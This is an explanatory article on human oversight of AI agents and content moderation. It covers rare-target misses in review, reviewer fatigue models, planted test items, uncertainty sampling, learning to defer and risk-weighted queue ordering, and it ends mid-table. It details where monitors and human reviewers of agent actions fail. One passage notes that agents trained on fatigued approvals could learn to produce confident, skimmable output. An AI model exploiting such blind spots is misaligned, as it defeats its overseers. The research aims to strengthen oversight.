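A reviewer's accuracy may also depend on how much of the queue is harmful. In 2005, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in images somewhat like the X-rays that airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people give up each search sooner after seeing many images without a target.

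*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) suggests instead that many people who miss a rare target have seen it but press the "absent" key out of habit. In the study, 20 young adults looked for tools among toys, birds and other objects. For half of them, the miss rate rose from 10% when tools appeared in half of the displays to 31% when they appeared in 2%. The other half could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and their miss rates were 4% and 10% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. If people approve commands the same way, a delay of a few seconds before execution would let them take back some of their mistakes.

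But a correction key can't help when people never look at the target. In an eye-tracking experiment by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, participants never looked at about 18% of the rare targets. The paper also cites studies that found the low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. Inattention seems to play a large part in the effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked 60 people's attention while they searched for rare or common targets, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

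The effect does not appear in every study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment in which even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. The effect was much larger in a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

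Reading the record of an agent's session is slower than glancing at a picture, so these miss rates aren't forecasts for AI oversight. Watching security cameras is a closer comparison. In a simulation reported by the trade site FMLink, people watching several cameras for two hours missed about 45% of threats when two threats appeared and 25% when 25 appeared. Both shifts were the same length, so fatigue from a longer shift can't explain the difference.

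If the effect carries over to agents' sessions, reviewers should also be more likely to recognize each harmful session when a monitor raises the harmful share of what they read, as in the invented example. As agents improve and fewer flags are real, reviewers may miss a larger share of the few harmful sessions left. People who read a random sample face the same difficulty, because harm is as rare in the sample as in the traffic it came from.

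### Planted test items

Airport security services in many countries use software called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-rays of some travelers' bags. A screener who detects the fake threat learns immediately that it was a test. These tests measure each screener's performance, which can't be measured from real bags because nobody knows how many weapons got through. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to take more training.

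Planted items may also sharpen attention. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a rare letter T among Ls. Planting extra Ts, and pointing them out after each answer, helped the students find a larger share of the ordinary Ts without more false alarms. In a second experiment, people looked for both Ts and Os, and planting only one of these letters did not improve detection of the other. Eye tracking offered a possible explanation, since participants looked earlier at shapes resembling the letter planted most often but did not examine more of each display. A company that planted only leaked passwords might therefore make its reviewers better at finding leaked passwords but not other problems.

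Other attempts to improve detection of rare targets have been less successful. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in later work, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, and the bursts also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding test images did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

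Planted items also take reviewers' time. The invented company had 472 flags a day and time to read 500 sessions, so it could plant 25 test sessions a day without displacing any real ones. After 20 days it would have 500 results, enough to estimate an 80% detection rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. If the queue were already full, the 25 tests would displace 25 flags, and reviewers would recognize about three fewer harmful sessions a day. To make up for that, the tests would have to raise the detection rate on real sessions from 80% to about 84%.

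Anthropic's experiment used a planted item to measure testers, without telling them afterward how they did. Companies could do the same with working reviewers, as long as the planted command can't run. The results would apply only to harm that resembles the planted items, and reviewers who learn to spot the fakes would look more accurate than they are.

### When escalating more makes things worse

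Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* uses a simulation to ask how many requests should go to a reviewer who tires. It covers 125 actions by coding agents, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. An automatic guard scores each action's risk from 0 to 100. It escalates those at or above a threshold and lets the rest run. The reviewer's reliability, *r*, depends on the number of reviews so far, *n*:

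*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before tiring. Up to that point, the reviewer catches every dangerous action. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onward.

Turan tried different thresholds and recorded the share of dangerous actions that got through, either because the guard let them run or because the reviewer missed them:

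| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at the best rate | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating too few actions lets dangerous ones run unread, but escalating all of them is also a mistake, because the reviewer becomes less reliable as the queue grows. With a capacity of 25, the first 65 reviews are equivalent to about 49 fully attentive ones, and each review after that adds only 0.2. At the best escalation rate, the reviewer sees 80 actions, which is equivalent to about 52 fully attentive reviews. Escalating all 125 raises that total to only about 61, so average reliability falls from about 65% to 48%. The guard rated the 45 extra actions least risky, but they arrive mixed in with the others, so some of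 them use up the reviewer's fresh attention before a dangerous action appears.

In this model, adding mild actions to the end of the queue would do no harm if the reviewer could take the riskiest ones first. Reviewers can rarely do that with live approval requests, because each command needs an answer as it arrives. The simulated reviewer tires from volume alone, even if every request is harmless.

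Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people, and says the result follows from that assumption. The curve also starts from a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers blocked only 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. If *r* were 17% of Turan's value at every point, the best escalation rates would stay the same, because every threshold would catch 17% as many dangerous actions. But the choice of rate would matter much less. With a capacity of 25, about 90% of dangerous actions would get through at the best rate, and 93% if the guard escalated everything.

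About two-thirds of the actions in Turan's study are dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, so 64% to 72% is not a target for a real system. Turan also had three AI personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, label the actions to see whether they agreed on what was risky. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human reviewers may agree more or less than these personas did.

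### Losing the skill to review

Rest can restore a tired reviewer's attention, but not expertise that has faded or that the reviewer never had. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using agents erodes the skills needed to oversee them. It builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. A developer who rarely writes code may get worse at judging it, and a beginner who always uses an agent may never learn to judge it.

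Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If companies train agents on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the agents will learn to produce more of it.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorize actions in the middle of a long plan. They partly accept a second objection, that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. But using those tools takes the same judgment they think people are losing, and the explanations can be wrong.

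Much of their evidence comes from other settings, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI help, or from people's own reports of losing focus. This evidence makes a decline in reviewing skill plausible but doesn't show how large it is. They propose remedies such as enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI, all of which would reduce the time available for review. They also recommend planting known errors in agents' work. A company that did this with the same reviewers for a year or more could find out whether their skills were fading and whether practice without AI helped.

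## When does it pay to ask a person about the cases the model is least sure of?

Uncertainty sampling goes back to *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994). Lewis and Gale wanted to train software to sort newswire stories by topic without having people label huge numbers of them. In uncertainty sampling, people label the texts that the software is least certain how to classify, rather than the texts most likely to belong to a topic, as in an earlier method called relevance sampling.

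In uncertainty sampling, developers train a model on a few labels, use it to score every unlabeled case, have people label the cases it is least sure of, retrain it, and repeat. Developers hope that a model that can choose its training data will reach greater accuracy with fewer labels, as Settles (2009) puts it in *Active Learning Literature Survey*. IEEE's *Active learning* still describes uncertainty sampling as the default strategy and the baseline for new ones.

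### Three measures of doubt

Suppose a monitor gives three probabilities for each action an agent proposes: that the right decision is to allow it, to ask the user, or to block it. Lecture slides such as the University of Maryland's *Active Learning* (2014) list three common scores for the monitor's doubt:

- Least confidence is 1 minus the highest probability.
- Margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities, so a small margin means a lot of doubt.
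- Entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the possible answers. With three answers, it runs from 0 bits, when one answer has all the probability, to 1.58 bits, when all three are equally likely.

| Action | Allow | Ask | Block | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 1.40 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 |
| Z | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 1.48 |

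For Z, the entropy is 0.52 × 0.94 + 2 × 0.24 × 2.06 = 1.48 bits. Least confidence would send X to a person, margin would send Y and entropy would send Z. Margin picks Y because it ignores all but the two most likely answers, a drawback Ko (2016) points out in *Active Learning*. With only two possible answers, all three scores always pick the case whose probability is nearest 0.5.

None of the scores reflects how much harm a mistake would do. Action Y almost certainly doesn't need blocking, while Z has a 24% chance of needing it, so most companies would rather have a person look at Z. Ranking by entropy favors Z only by luck, because entropy would give the same score to an action with a 52% chance of needing a block, or to one where the only question was which of three harmless folders to use.

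### Doubt that more labels would remove

A model can be at 50% because people are evenly split or because it has too little data. Suppose it estimates how often people prefer a short answer to a long one by counting their past choices. For recipes it has 200 choices, split 100 to 100. For legal questions it has two, one each way. The two estimates are equally uncertain by all three scores, but one more label would move the recipe estimate by about a quarter of a percentage point and the legal estimate to 33% or 67%.

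A model may be unsure about legal questions because it has too little data. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty, and more labels will reduce it. The model may also be unsure about recipes because people's tastes differ. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however many labels are collected. A label is useful for training only if it can change the model's answers, so labeling is worthwhile only when the uncertainty is epistemic. Basic uncertainty sampling selects cases of both kinds for labeling.

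When people compare two AI answers, much of the doubt is of the second kind. In *TaP* (2025), agreement among human annotators only approached 80%. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats each annotator's label as a random draw from a population with divided preferences, so a label on an evenly split pair is a coin toss. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) let annotators consult search engines and AI models, and discarded any pair that an annotator still couldn't decide. This keeps noise out of the training data but also removes evidence about which questions divide people.

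The distinction works differently for escalation, because a person may have information that the model can't get. For example, a particular user knows whether they meant to let an agent overwrite a project's history, but Claude Code's classifier couldn't learn this from any amount of training data.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose a score that considers both how close a comparison is and how much remains to be learned about it. Their model estimates how much better the first answer is than the second, with a margin of error. Three invented comparisons show how the score works:

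| Comparison | Estimated difference | Margin of error | Margin of error minus distance from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | ±1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | ±0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.05 | ±0.1 | 0.05 |

A rule based on the widest margin of error would pick comparison 1, even though the first answer is almost certainly better. Uncertainty sampling would pick comparison 3, whose estimate is nearest zero, although earlier labels have already made that estimate quite precise. Zhao and Jun's score picks comparison 2.

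The combined score did best overall in tests on public preference data from Anthropic. The tests added labels in batches of 50 and averaged results over 50 runs. A method that aims for broad coverage of the data did well early but then stalled, while uncertainty sampling lagged at first and caught up later.

Zhao and Jun's theory suggests that their method can need far fewer labels than one that spreads them evenly. Suppose 99 of 100 unrelated comparisons are clear and one has a true difference of only 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the even method needs about 10,000 labels to get every comparison right, while theirs needs about 200. But in their model, a difference of 0.1 means that 52.5% of people prefer one answer and 47.5% the other. About half of the 200 labels would go to that one comparison, even though getting it wrong would hardly matter.

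### When a review is worth its cost

Training labels help with future cases, whereas an escalation has to be worthwhile for the case at hand. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces the simplest rule for escalating back to C. K. Chow's work of 1970. Under Chow's reject rule, the machine declines to decide when its doubt is too great, which means it hands over a case when the expected cost of its own error exceeds the cost of a review.

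Suppose that allowing a harmful action costs 50 units, blocking a harmless one costs 1, and a review costs 0.4. If *p* is the probability of harm, allowing the action has an expected cost of 50*p* and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The machine would choose the cheaper, and a review is worthwhile if even that costs more than 0.4:

| Probability of harm | Expected cost of allowing | Expected cost of blocking | Best decision |
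|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.995 | Allow |
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 | Review |
| 50% | 25.00 | 0.50 | Review |
| 90% | 45.00 | 0.10 | Block |

Human review is worthwhile for any action with a probability of harm between 0.8% and 60%. It is most valuable at around 2%, where allowing and blocking have about the same expected loss. At 50%, the machine can block the action with little expected loss, so a person adds less. Uncertainty sampling would put the 50% case first, so it is a poor guide to escalation when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

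This calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. If a reviewer approved harmful actions at the same rate, and each action had a 2% chance of being harmful, the expected loss from missed harm would be 0.86 per action (0.02 × 0.86 × 50). Adding 0.4 for the review brings the total to 1.26, so the expected loss would be lower if the machine blocked such actions without asking anyone.

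### Learning to defer

Learning to defer accounts for the reviewer's mistakes by estimating, for each case, how likely the machine and the person are to be right. Suppose the machine is right 55% of the time on sarcastic posts and people are right 58% of the time. On posts in regional slang, the machine is right 75% of the time and people 95%. Human review improves accuracy by 3 percentage points on the sarcastic posts and by 20 on the slang, so learning to defer sends people the slang, whereas uncertainty sampling sends them the sarcastic posts.

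Some versions train the model and the deferral rule together and ignore the model's mistakes on cases it would hand over, so the model can specialize in the cases it keeps. Alves and colleagues warn that this is risky if staffing changes, because when people are away, the model has to decide the cases it was not trained to handle.

Another difficulty is that the best reviewer can't take every case. Alves and colleagues designed DeCCaF to assign cases while keeping within each person's workload. One model estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent, and a second estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. Both are trained to give more weight to the more serious kind of mistake. The system divides the cases into batches, such as a day's work, and sets how many each analyst can take. A solver then searches for the assignment with the best expected result for the whole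 batch.

Planning assignments for the whole batch matters because the best analyst for one case may be needed more on another. Suppose Ana would be right 95% of the time on the first case and 90% on the second, and Ben would be right 90% of the time on the first and 60% on the second. If each can take one case, assigning Ana the first and Ben the second yields 1.55 correct decisions on average, while swapping them yields 1.80.

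The second model needs only one analyst's verdict on each past case, which is the kind of record companies usually have. Many earlier methods required every analyst to judge every training case.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of one million synthetic bank-account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. A separate model flagged suspicious applications, which the system divided among nine simulated analysts and a classifier. The six test scenarios varied the number of flags and the relative cost of mistakes. In the two at the main cost setting, missing a fraud cost about 17 times as much as rejecting an honest applicant. These are the average costs per 100 flagged applications, in units of one missed fraud:

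| Who decides | Fewer flags | More flags |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| An earlier learning-to-defer method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

Across all six scenarios, Alves and colleagues report an average saving of 8.4%, which is roughly DeCCaF's advantage over the earlier method. Their results imply a saving of about 13% over random assignment. In one scenario, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment. Missed fraud was most expensive in that scenario, and the model of the analysts ranked their chances of being right less accurately than chance. The analysts were also simulated, using formulas with set error rates and no fatigue.

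DeCCaF learns about its analysts from past records, while *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) studies a system that learns as it assigns cases. Wu, Kher and Smyth prove that, if the accuracy of every person and machine is known, the best policy gives each case to the one with the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a fixed penalty for using their time. A scarce expert has a high penalty and so receives only the cases where the expert's advantage is large.

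In practice, the system has to learn both the accuracy of each person or machine and how much to lower their score to keep them to their share of cases. It keeps a tally for each one that goes up when they receive more than their share and down when they receive less. In the main tests, the score was the predicted accuracy minus half the tally. For a person who should get 10% of cases, each assignment adds 0.9 to the tally and lowers their score by 0.45. Each case that goes elsewhere raises the score by 0.05, until the tally is back to zero.

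Wu, Kher and Smyth's method had a lower error rate than random assignment in tests on images, text and tabular data, including one that paired a neural network with a human annotator's existing labels. Having to learn during the task did add errors. In a medical-imaging test with two AI classifiers sharing the work equally, the method's error rate was about 23%, compared with 16% for a benchmark that had the test answers in advance and no workload limits.

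A simple rule that always followed the current estimates did about as well as one that deliberately experimented. Wu, Kher and Smyth suggest this is because the workload shares guarantee everyone some cases, so the system keeps learning about everyone. But the system also learned the right answer immediately after every decision. In AI oversight, nobody may ever find out whether an unreviewed action was harmful.

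### Choosing which comparisons people label

Developers often train language models on preference comparisons, in which a person or an AI judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers, and others train the language model on them directly. Recent experiments have had mixed results on whether choosing the comparisons carefully helps.

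Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found little benefit. They trained four models with up to seven billion parameters, starting from 10,000 examples per dataset, and repeated each main run three times. Their selection method first chose the prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs of answers that the model rated furthest apart. AI judges supplied the labels and also scored the trained models against their starting versions. With GPT-5-mini as judge on the harmlessness data, random selection won for all three models tested:

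| Model | Win rate, random selection | Win rate, active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

With other judges, the differences were mostly small or inconsistent. Active selection did seem to prevent some training runs from collapsing. In one setting, Gemma-2B lost 9.6 percentage points on standard ability tests with random selection and almost nothing with active selection, although the random runs varied enormously. Win rates were misleading in such cases. During one collapse, the model's win rate rose above 70% even though it ended up giving empty answers to all 16 test prompts.

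Active selection also took 181 seconds per training cycle instead of 9. That matters when an AI judge supplies the labels, but three extra minutes of computing would be worthwhile if it saved people much work. The win rates are the more serious problem. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own fresh answers are already varied and relevant enough for random selection to work well. However, they tested only one selection method, whose second step picks pairs that the model can easily tell apart. The result is therefore weak evidence about methods like Zhao and Jun's, which select unresolved comparisons.

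*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger benefit from dividing the labeling between people and AI. GPT-4o labels every comparison, and a reward model learns from its labels. The system then ranks the comparisons by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o. It keeps the labels with the strongest agreement and reverses those with the strongest disagreement. People label the comparisons ranked just above the reversed ones, where GPT-4o's labels are likely to include many mistakes that the system can't reliably correct. The cycle then repeats with a new reward model.

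On Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers, human labels for 6% of the comparisons raised accuracy on a separate test set from 74.7% to 89.6%. On a dataset of summaries, human labels for 7% raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Compared with random selection, the gain per human label was 15.9 times as large on the first dataset and 5.3 times as large on the second. Language models trained on the resulting data also did slightly better than those trained entirely on human labels, with win rates of 58.1% and 55.7% respectively on the first dataset.

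But choosing the right comparisons explains only part of this gain. RLTHF also repeats each human label several times in the training data and leaves out many doubtful AI labels. In a separate test on the first dataset, five rounds of targeted human labels raised accuracy from 75.0% to 75.8% without these two steps and to 87.7% with them. A random sample of human labels might also do much better with the same two steps.

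Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested routing more directly, with a slow, capable AI judge (DeepSeek-R1) in the role a person might have. A fast reward model decides most comparisons and passes the rest to the judge. It measures doubt by how far a comparison is from its training data. Close calls between familiar answers stay with the reward model, because the judge may be no better at settling a matter of taste. On RM-Bench, a test in which the style of the answers can mislead, the judge helped more when it received the doubtful comparisons than when it received the same number at random:

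| Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, most doubtful sent | Accuracy, random selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

At 2%, the advantage is negligible, which is discouraging for human review, where budgets are often below 2%. The doubtful comparisons also took the judge longer. At the 44.1% level, the time added by judging was about 19% higher than with random selection. If people slow down in the same way, a given number of reviewer hours will cover fewer doubtful cases than random ones.

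The benefit was also smaller when Xu, Lu and colleagues used the router to train a language model. With about 18% of comparisons routed, the model's win rate on the Arena-Hard test rose from 28.1% to 29.8%, compared with 28.5% for random routing.

### Errors the model is sure about

All of these methods depend on the model being somewhat uncertain when it is wrong. A confident error gets a low uncertainty score, so no person sees it and retraining adds no label to correct it. In the hardest part of RM-Bench, the reward model alone was right 44.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Routing 44.1% of the whole benchmark to the judge raised accuracy on that part to 65.3%, but the judge alone would have reached 78.9%. The 13.6-point gap comes from comparisons that were not sent to the judge because they looked familiar.

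One response is to improve calibration, which means making a model's stated confidence match how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model states 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time. Poor calibration can easily make a cost rule give the wrong result. In the example above, review becomes worthwhile at a 0.8% probability of harm, so a monitor that estimates the risk at 0.5% when it is actually 3% will let through actions that a person should review. In Alves and colleagues' tests, the classifier's stated probabilities were off by 1.1 to 4.8 percentage points on average, after weighting for cost.

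However, calibration doesn't identify individual errors. The invented company has 20 harmful sessions a day that look like its roughly 99,500 ordinary ones. A perfectly calibrated monitor would give every one of these sessions a 0.02% chance of being harmful. This would be accurate for the group, but reviewers still wouldn't see any of the 20. A common calibration method also scales all of a model's confidence scores in the same way. With two possible answers, this leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so reviewers who always take the 500 most doubtful cases will see the same 500 as before.

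Developers can also add a diversity term, which favors cases unlike those people have already labeled, or unlike others in the same batch. Along with measures of distance from the training data, this can catch cases where the model is confident about unfamiliar material. Disagreement among a committee of models can also reveal uncertainty that a single model doesn't show. But the diversity term and distance measures compare cases using the model's own features. If a harmful session looks ordinary in those features, a diversity term will give it low priority, as if people had already labeled cases like it.

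Random queries don't depend on the model's features or its confidence. Alves and colleagues suggest sending each analyst some randomly chosen cases, partly to keep the model of their skills up to date. This would also make performance reviews fairer, since a good analyst who gets all the hardest cases may look like a poor one. In RLTHF, people do a small check of the most confident labels, looking at fewer than one comparison in 1,000. This should reveal whether GPT-4o has misunderstood the task, but it could easily miss a narrower problem. If 1% of the confident labels were wrong, a random sample of 100 would include no wrong ones more than a third of the time.

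Random queries find more errors when errors are common. GPT-4o's initial labels on the helpful and harmless data were wrong about a quarter of the time, so 25 random comparisons would include about six mistakes. The invented company's monitor misses 28 harmful sessions a day among the roughly 99,500 it doesn't flag. If the company used 25 of its 500 daily reviews on randomly chosen unflagged sessions, and reviewers recognized 80% of the harmful ones they read, they would find one about every six months. These reviews can help estimate how much harm the monitor misses, but collecting 20 examples to retrain it would take about ten years.

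## In what order should flagged cases be reviewed?

Uncertainty sampling favors cases whose labels will improve a model. A moderator with a queue of flagged posts usually has a different aim, which is to prevent as much harm as possible before the shift ends. Risk-weighted flagging serves that aim by ranking each case by its expected harm, divided by the time a review takes:

priority = probability of harm × severity × exposure / review time

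For a social-media post, severity is the harm done each time someone sees it, and exposure is the number of views it will get if nobody removes it. Past views don't count, because a review can't undo them. Review time matters because reviewers have limited time. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar measure at Facebook called review value, which is the bad experiences a review prevents relative to the effort it takes.

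Four invented posts show how the formula reorders a queue:

| Post | Probability of harm | Severity | Views to come | Review time | Expected harm | Harm per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 200 | 1 min | 180 | 180 |
| B | 60% | 2 | 5,000 | 2 min | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| C | 30% | 10 | 4,000 | 10 min | 12,000 | 1,200 |
| D | 5% | 20 | 50,000 | 5 min | 50,000 | 10,000 |

Ranking by probability alone gives the order A, B, C, D, while ranking by expected harm per minute of review gives D, B, C, A. Post C comes after B in the second ranking because it carries twice as much expected harm but takes five times as long to review. In seven minutes, a reviewer using the first ranking would finish A and B, have too little time left for C, and prevent 6,180 units of expected harm. With the second ranking, the reviewer would finish D and B and prevent 56,000 units.

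Post D has a 19 in 20 chance of being harmless, so a reviewer who follows the second order will remove fewer posts, and a manager who counts removals may conclude that the queue has got worse. Facebook tracked how many reviews led to action, partly to avoid spending too much time on benign posts, but post A does better on that measure. A queue of mostly harmless posts does have a drawback, because people tend to miss rare targets. For the same reason, people may detect more harm if they see only agent runs that a monitor has already flagged.

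### Deciding what counts as severe

A platform can check its probabilities against reviewers' verdicts and its forecasts of views against actual view counts, but such data can't settle whether a threat should count five or ten times as much as an insult. That is a value judgment, and it affects the order of the queue as much as any forecast does, because doubling a severity weight has the same effect on a case's priority as doubling its probability.

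Small errors in the weights may not matter. In the example, D stays first as long as its severity is above 6, and C overtakes B only if its severity rises from 10 to more than 25. But a wrong weight moves every post of that type in the same direction, while a wrong forecast misplaces only one post. If reviewers can't finish the queue and one type of harm is overrated, they will never reach some posts of other types.

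Makhijani and colleagues simulated a related trade-off, using weights for topics instead of severity. They ranked posts by

predicted views × max(1, *W* × *p*₁, *W* × *p*₂, *W* × *p*₃),

where *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the probabilities that a post is about civic affairs, health or COVID. With *W* = 4, a post that is 80% likely to be about health ranks as if it had 3.2 times its predicted views, while one that is 20% likely gets no boost. As *W* rose, reviewers covered more of the widely seen posts on these topics but fewer widely seen posts overall. A weight of 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain for the topics at what Makhijani and colleagues call a modest loss of overall coverage. They hid the scales on their graphs, so readers can't judge how modest it was.

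Measuring exposure by views is also a value judgment, because it treats harm as proportional to the audience. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted an AI-generated video in which a Scottish councillor appeared to make inflammatory remarks about refugees. The councillor and another person reported it, but Meta's systems did not prioritize it for human review and it stayed up, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026). The video and its album had just over 5,000 views. Whatever Meta's actual reason for not acting, a ranking by views would have put the video far down the queue, even though a fake quotation can badly damage a local politician if only her constituents see it.

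In September 2026, the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that Meta set up to rule on disputed posts, ordered the company to remove the video. Its decision, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), found that the video contained hate speech against refugees. The Board also wants Meta to prioritize AI-generated content when people report it, according to *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* (Bell, 2026). Like Facebook's topic weights, this would lead reviewers to see reported AI content sooner and make other reported posts wait longer.

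### Three rules for ranking posts

Exposure is hard to forecast on social media, because nobody knows which posts will spread. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, compare three existing ways of ranking a moderation queue:

- Probability of violation alone, which LinkedIn has used.
- Views in the most recent period times the probability of violation, which Meta has used.
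- Predicted remaining views times the probability of violation, which Meta's researchers considered in their work on QUEST.

None of these includes severity or review time, although a platform could add both.

The rule based on recent views resembles the *cμ* rule from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Under the *cμ* rule, a worker takes the job with the highest product of *c*, the cost of keeping the job waiting for an hour, and *μ*, the number of such jobs the worker can finish in an hour. Suppose job P costs $6 for each hour it waits and takes two hours to finish, while job Q costs $4 for each hour it waits and takes one hour. Starting with P makes Q wait two hours, which costs $8. Starting with Q makes P wait one hour, which costs $6. The rule correctly picks Q, whose product is 4, over P, whose product is 3 (6 × ½). Multiplying by *μ* is the same as dividing by the time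 a job takes, as in the expected-harm formula.

This reasoning assumes that the worker will eventually reach both jobs. On a large platform, reviewers never reach most posts, and posts lose their audience while they wait. The *cμ/θ* rule accounts for this by dividing by *θ*, the rate at which waiting jobs leave the queue without service. A post that gets 300 views an hour and fades at a rate of 0.5 per hour has about 600 expected views left (300 / 0.5). One that gets 100 views an hour and fades at a rate of 0.05 per hour has about 2,000. If the two are equally likely to violate the rules, ranking by recent views puts the first ahead. But when reviewers will probably reach only one, it is better to rank by remaining views and review the second.

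Mathematicians have proved that each rule is optimal or nearly optimal under certain conditions. But the proofs assume that the way harm from waiting changes over time is known in advance, whereas a platform has to watch a post to learn how popular it is.

### When it pays to wait

An example from Gocmen and colleagues shows how both queueing rules can go wrong. There are three types of post, and each has a cost for every period in which it remains unreviewed:

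| Type | Cost in the first period | Cost in each of the next four periods | Total without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| BlueVideo | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| RedVideo | 3 | 6 | 27 |

Each period, one Text post and one video arrive, and the reviewer can handle one post. The video is equally likely to be a BlueVideo or a RedVideo, and the platform can't tell which until the next period. A review prevents the loss from that post in the current period and all later ones.

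Both rules send the new video to the reviewer, because it causes a larger loss than the Text post in the current period (3 against 2) and a larger expected total loss (15 against 10). Since another video arrives every period, the reviewer never reads a Text post, and the platform loses an average of 10 per period.

A better policy is to review the new Text post and let the video wait. Each video then causes a loss of 3 in its first period. Half turn out to be BlueVideos, which need no review because they will do no more harm. The other half are RedVideos, which the reviewer reviews in their second period, preventing a further loss of 24. In those periods the new Text post goes unreviewed and eventually causes a loss of 10. The average loss is therefore 3 + ½ × 10 = 8 per period, 20% less than under either rule, because the reviewer no longer reviews videos that turn out to be BlueVideos.

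Waiting to review a case is worthwhile only if the platform will soon learn something useful and much of the harm will not yet have happened by then. A command that deletes a live database does not meet the second condition, because it does all its damage at once.

### An index that allows for waiting

Gocmen and colleagues turn this idea into an index, a score the platform can calculate for each post separately. They compare the platform to a skier who can rent skis each day or buy a pair, without knowing how many days they will ski. Reviewing a post is like buying, because it takes reviewer time once and ends the harm. Leaving the post in the queue is like renting for another day.

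Let *γ* be the price of a review, which rises as reviewers become scarcer. If *i* describes what the platform knows about a post, such as its age and its views so far, the lowest expected cost from that point on is

*V*(*i*) = min(*γ*, *c*(*i*) + *F*(*i*)).

Here *c*(*i*) is the cost of leaving the post up for the current period, and *F*(*i*) is the average value of *V* in the next period. The index is *c*(*i*) + *F*(*i*), the expected cost of not reviewing the post now. Since *V* can't exceed *γ*, future harm adds at most *γ* to the index. If the post turns out to be dangerous, the platform can still pay for a review in the next period.

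In the example, *γ* works out at 10, which is the cost that one extra review would save by covering another Text post. The index then puts the posts in the better order:

| Post | Cost this period | Future cost with the cap | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
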